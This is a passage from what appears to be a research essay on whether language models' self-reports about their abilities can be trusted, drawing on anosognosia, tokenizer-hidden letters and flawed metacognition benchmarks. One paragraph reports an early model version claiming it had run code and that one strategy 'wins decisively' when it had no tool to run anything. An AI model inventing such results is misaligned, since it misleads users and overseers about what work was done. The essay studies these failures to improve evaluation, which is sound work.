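Unlike these imposed deficits, a tokenizer is present from the start of training, so a model has more opportunity to learn about it. The training text contains correct spellings and letter counts, and a model that gets them wrong incurs a higher loss. Developers usually quantize a model after training, when it can no longer learn from the effects. Models' failure to report quantization is therefore weak evidence that they cannot recognise their difficulties with letters.

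Checking for departures from normal activations could help detect degradation from quantization, but not the information hidden by subword tokenization, because the model has always used subword tokens.

The explanation for mirages may apply better to letter counting. People who write about the letters in a word usually give an answer and rarely admit that they cannot tell. A model trained on that text has many examples of answering and few of declining, like a vision-language model trained on questions that always come with the right image. The model could then miscount confidently even if it has some internal sign of difficulty, because it has not learned to act on that sign.

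Researchers could test this by training a model to decline letter questions that it is likely to get wrong. The model might learn only to refuse when it sees certain words, or it might become more reluctant to answer in general. To check for these problems, researchers would have to test it on kinds of token absent from the training examples and measure how often it refused questions it could answer.

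Researchers could also vary the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues have already trained models that differ only in their tokenizers. If the same word is hard for one model and easy for another, researchers can check whether each model's confidence reflects how hard the word is for that model. The cause of the difficulty would be known, which is the main advantage of an imposed deficit, and each model would have had its tokenizer throughout training.

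## Designing evaluations that use self-report

Developers already use what models say about themselves to assess their honesty, confidence and even welfare. Some evaluations check these statements against behaviour. Others treat the statement itself as the result, which is risky if a model can be as wrong about itself as a patient with anosognosia.

### Current uses

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its main answer with a "confession" that lists the answer's shortcomings. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, so a model that admits to breaking an instruction gains reward instead of losing it. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the confession covers how well the model followed instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was uncertain about.

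Quartz quotes OpenAI as saying that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", but they can surface only what the model detects. A model that miscounts the letters in a word without any internal sign of error could write an honest confession that doesn't mention the mistake.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes interviews about the model's circumstances. Another Claude model conducted about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions. When a question concerned something potentially negative, Mythos 5.1 rated its sentiment from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the average was 4.41. Its positions were consistent across interviews, and the rating changed by only 0.69 points when interviewers pushed for positive answers instead of negative ones.

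A model's self-reports can be consistent without being accurate, just as a patient can deny a paralysis every day. Self-reports can also change with what the model has read. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41 percent, but at only 15 to 35 percent after receiving internal documents. Nobody has an outside measurement that could show which estimate was better.

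Claims about actions are easier to check. In one coding conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 proposed two strategies for a computer game and wrote, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no tool for running code, so it could not have run either strategy. Anthropic also used a system that translates a model's activations into text, and the translation indicated that the model had invented the result. Such translations can be wrong, but the conversation alone shows that the claim was false.

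### A questionnaire written for people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. One of the three metacognition tests is the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, an 18-statement questionnaire designed for people. The model rates how often each statement applies to it, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). One statement is about accepting one's own limitations as a way of dealing with problems.

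Li and colleagues treat higher questionnaire ratings as better, writing that such ratings "often constitute evidence of stronger metacognitive competence". They use the questionnaire for two reasons. First, they argue that people and models with limited metacognition typically lack access to their own internal states, so a high rating suggests that a model or person has this access. Second, they want to compare models directly with people, which is possible because both can answer the same questions.

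Anosognosia is a counterexample to the first argument, because patients who cannot tell that they are paralyzed rate their abilities too high rather than too low. Comparing models with people works only if a rating means the same thing for both, and a model may give itself a high rating because that is how its training text describes capable assistants.

The benchmark's results don't support the assumption either. Across the 18 models, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with most of the other abilities. If high self-ratings were a good sign of competence, most of those correlations should have been positive. The evidence is limited because 18 models is a small sample and many come from the same few developers. Li and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure something only weakly connected to the other abilities, or something that training has neglected.

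The questionnaire still affects the ranking. It is one of three metacognition tests, and each of the four test groups counts equally, so it makes up a twelfth of the overall score. A model could raise its questionnaire score from 50 to 100 by choosing higher ratings, with no change in ability. That would add about 4.2 points to its overall score, when the models' totals ranged only from 45.8 to 66.1.

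Another of the metacognition tests does compare stated confidence with correctness. It sorts answers into ten confidence bands and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. But this does not measure discrimination, so a model that stated 50 percent confidence in every answer and got half right would score perfectly.

Li and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring of three human groups beat the median model by 50.6 percent on self-awareness. However, they assigned people a score of 100 for recognising their own writing because three people in a pilot study had made no mistakes. This assumption may account for part of the human advantage.

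### Rules drawn from the clinic

The clinical studies and the experiments on models suggest seven rules for a better evaluation.

1. Pair every self-rating with measured performance, because the same rating can be accurate for one patient and badly wrong for another. Beccherle and colleagues note that the VATA-m also includes one-handed actions and impossible ones, to catch patients who give implausible answers. A letter test could likewise include very easy items and some that nobody could answer, such as counting the r's in a word that the question leaves out.
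2. Test each ability separately. A patient may know about a paralysis and not about neglect. If an evaluation averages a model's self-knowledge over many subjects, good judgement about facts can hide poor judgement about letters.
3. Ask before, during and after the attempt. Some patients notice a failure only while it is happening, and others notice it and then forget. When asking for a forecast, researchers should turn off hidden reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did.
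4. Compare first-person with third-person wording. Some patients overestimate what they could do but not what the examiner could do in the same condition. A researcher could ask a model for its own chance of success and for that of another model with the same tokenizer. Anthropic ran a related test in which Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour. It was more lenient when told that Claude had written them, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.
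5. Record actions as well as statements. Some patients deny a paralysis and still avoid two-handed tasks. For a model, the relevant actions include spelling the word out, running code and withdrawing an answer. Using more than one method also matters because, as Beccherle and colleagues report, some patients got conflicting results from the VATA-m and from a test in which they chose the easier of two tasks.
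6. Include an outside predictor as a baseline. If a simple rule based on word length predicts the model's errors as well as the model does, the model's confidence may reflect nothing more than word length.
7. Keep some deficits out of any training. Patients who hear the same interview repeatedly can learn the expected answers, and models trained to report their own precision failed on unfamiliar kinds of quantization. A model trained to judge its letter counts should therefore also face tasks that the training left out, such as finding a letter's position.

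Reporting results as numbers is also better than sorting models into types. Cacioli sorted 20 models into profiles such as "blanket confidence" and "selective sensitivity", but shifting the cut-offs by five percentage points changed the profiles of nine or ten of them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical evaluation, researchers train two models on the same text, one with subword tokens and one with bytes. Each model does two counting tasks. In the letter task, it counts how often a letter appears in a word or phrase, such as the r's in a ten-letter word. In the meaning task, it counts the items in a list that belong to one category, such as the fruits among ten words. Both tasks require counting targets in a sequence, but the subword tokenizer hides the targets only in the letter task. With each answer, the models also state their chance of being right.

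Both tasks must be equally hard for each model, because a harder task usually produces more overconfidence. In a pilot run, the researchers lengthen or shorten the items until each model gets about 60 percent right on both tasks. The byte model will probably need longer letter items than the subword model. The researchers then test each model on 800 new items of each kind.

Evaluators who cannot match task difficulty could use a measure that adjusts for it. Liu and colleagues describe one such measure, meta-d′/d′, which divides how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones by how well the model does the task.

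| Model | Task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | Letters | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Subword | Meaning | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Byte | Letters | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Byte | Meaning | 60% | 71% | 11 points |

The subword model is 30 − 12 = 18 points more overconfident about letters than about meaning, compared with 15 − 11 = 4 points for the byte model. The byte model receives every letter, so hidden letters can't explain its 4-point difference, which might arise because spelling questions look easy. Subtracting that difference leaves an estimated 18 − 4 = 14 points of overconfidence associated with subword tokens.

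With 800 items in each row, the 95 percent margin of error on that estimate is about 7 points either way. With 200 items it would be nearly 14 points, and the estimate would be barely distinguishable from zero. These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. The researchers would also need several models of each kind, because two training runs can differ by chance.

If both models had been 18 points more overconfident about letters, the estimate would be zero, and the extra overconfidence would more likely come from something about letter questions in general than from the tokenizer.

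The 14 points still don't show whether the subword model can tell its correct counts from its incorrect ones. The next table gives four possible results for its letter task, all with 60 percent accuracy, and uses AUROC to measure discrimination.

| Interpretation | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 78% | 38% | 2 points | 0.85 |
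| Awareness with overconfidence | 94% | 84% | 30 points | 0.85 |
| Learned caution | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Neither | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.50 |

The subword model's 30 points of overconfidence are consistent with both "awareness with overconfidence" and "neither", so the researchers need the AUROC to tell which applies. If they measured only overconfidence, learned caution would look like the best result.

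The subword model's AUROC also has to exceed that of a second model predicting the same errors from outside. Suppose the second model sees the same words and a sample of the subword model's graded answers, and predicts errors in the remaining answers with an AUROC of 0.65. If the subword model scores 0.85, it probably has information about its own processing that the second model lacks. If it also scores 0.65, its confidence could still help a user, but that confidence might come from cues available to both models, such as repeated letters.

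The byte model can help identify learned caution. If it reports as much doubt about its letter counts as the subword model does, both probably learned this from text about other models' difficulties.

Finally, the researchers let the subword model run code instead of answering directly. Each use should carry a small penalty, because otherwise the model could run code for every word. An aware model would use the tool mainly on words it would otherwise miscount, while a model that had only learned caution would use it about as often on words it could count.

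### Caution that looks like awareness

A model that declines everything can look aware of its limits. AwarenessBench includes a test that asks a model in a separate conversation whether it can answer a question. The model gets credit for saying yes to a question it answers correctly and for saying no to one it gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 20 of 100 hard questions correctly. The one that always says no scores 80 and the one that always says yes scores 20, even though neither distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

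This happened in Cacioli's tests, where DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers. The remedy is to report separately how often a model declines questions it would get right and how often it declines questions it would get wrong.

Changing how a test scores refusals helps only partly. Anthropic scored a test of factual knowledge by adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving nothing for declining. A model that can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly would score 20 by answering them all, 60 by declining only the ones it would get wrong, and zero by declining everything. But a model that can answer only 40 would score −20 by answering everything, so it could do better by declining everything, even if it couldn't tell which questions it would get right.

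The rate at which a model declines to answer is also a poor measure by itself. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Their net scores were nearly the same.

The other error is to treat a correct general disclaimer as knowledge about a particular answer. In Anthropic's interviews, 89.8 percent of Mythos 5.1's responses included a warning that its self-reports are unreliable because it lacks strong introspective abilities, and 93.9 percent included a warning that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic does not attribute the second warning to advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the model may have learned it from text that discusses the problem. Both warnings may well be true, but they appear in too many responses to show which reports deserve less trust.

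The same applies to counting letters. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 letter counts wrong and adds a warning about tokens to 90 percent of both its wrong and right answers. The warning then appears on 36 wrong answers and 54 right ones, so 40 percent of the answers with a warning are wrong, the same error rate as across all 100 answers. If the model instead warned about 80 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, 32 of the 38 answers with a warning (84 percent) would be wrong. Only in the second case could a user use the warnings to decide which counts to check.

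### Which decisions can rest on self-report

Self-report can help people decide which answers to recheck, when a model should use a tool, and where to look for faults. For the first two, someone must have measured how well that model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the same kind of task. Looking for faults requires less, because a model's reports of its own faults can be useful leads even if they are often wrong.

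The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence than a flag. Users who recheck only the flagged answers can't tell how many errors the model misses, so they should also recheck a random sample of the rest. If 5 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, they can estimate that about 5% of all unflagged answers are wrong and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

Other decisions require outside measurement, including whether a model is accurate enough for a particular use, whether it has a representational blind spot, and whether a new tokenizer or further training has removed one. Measurement matters most after developers have trained a model on its self-reports, because the training may change the model's reports about an ability without changing the ability. Anyone who needs to know whether a model ran a test should check the record of its actions.
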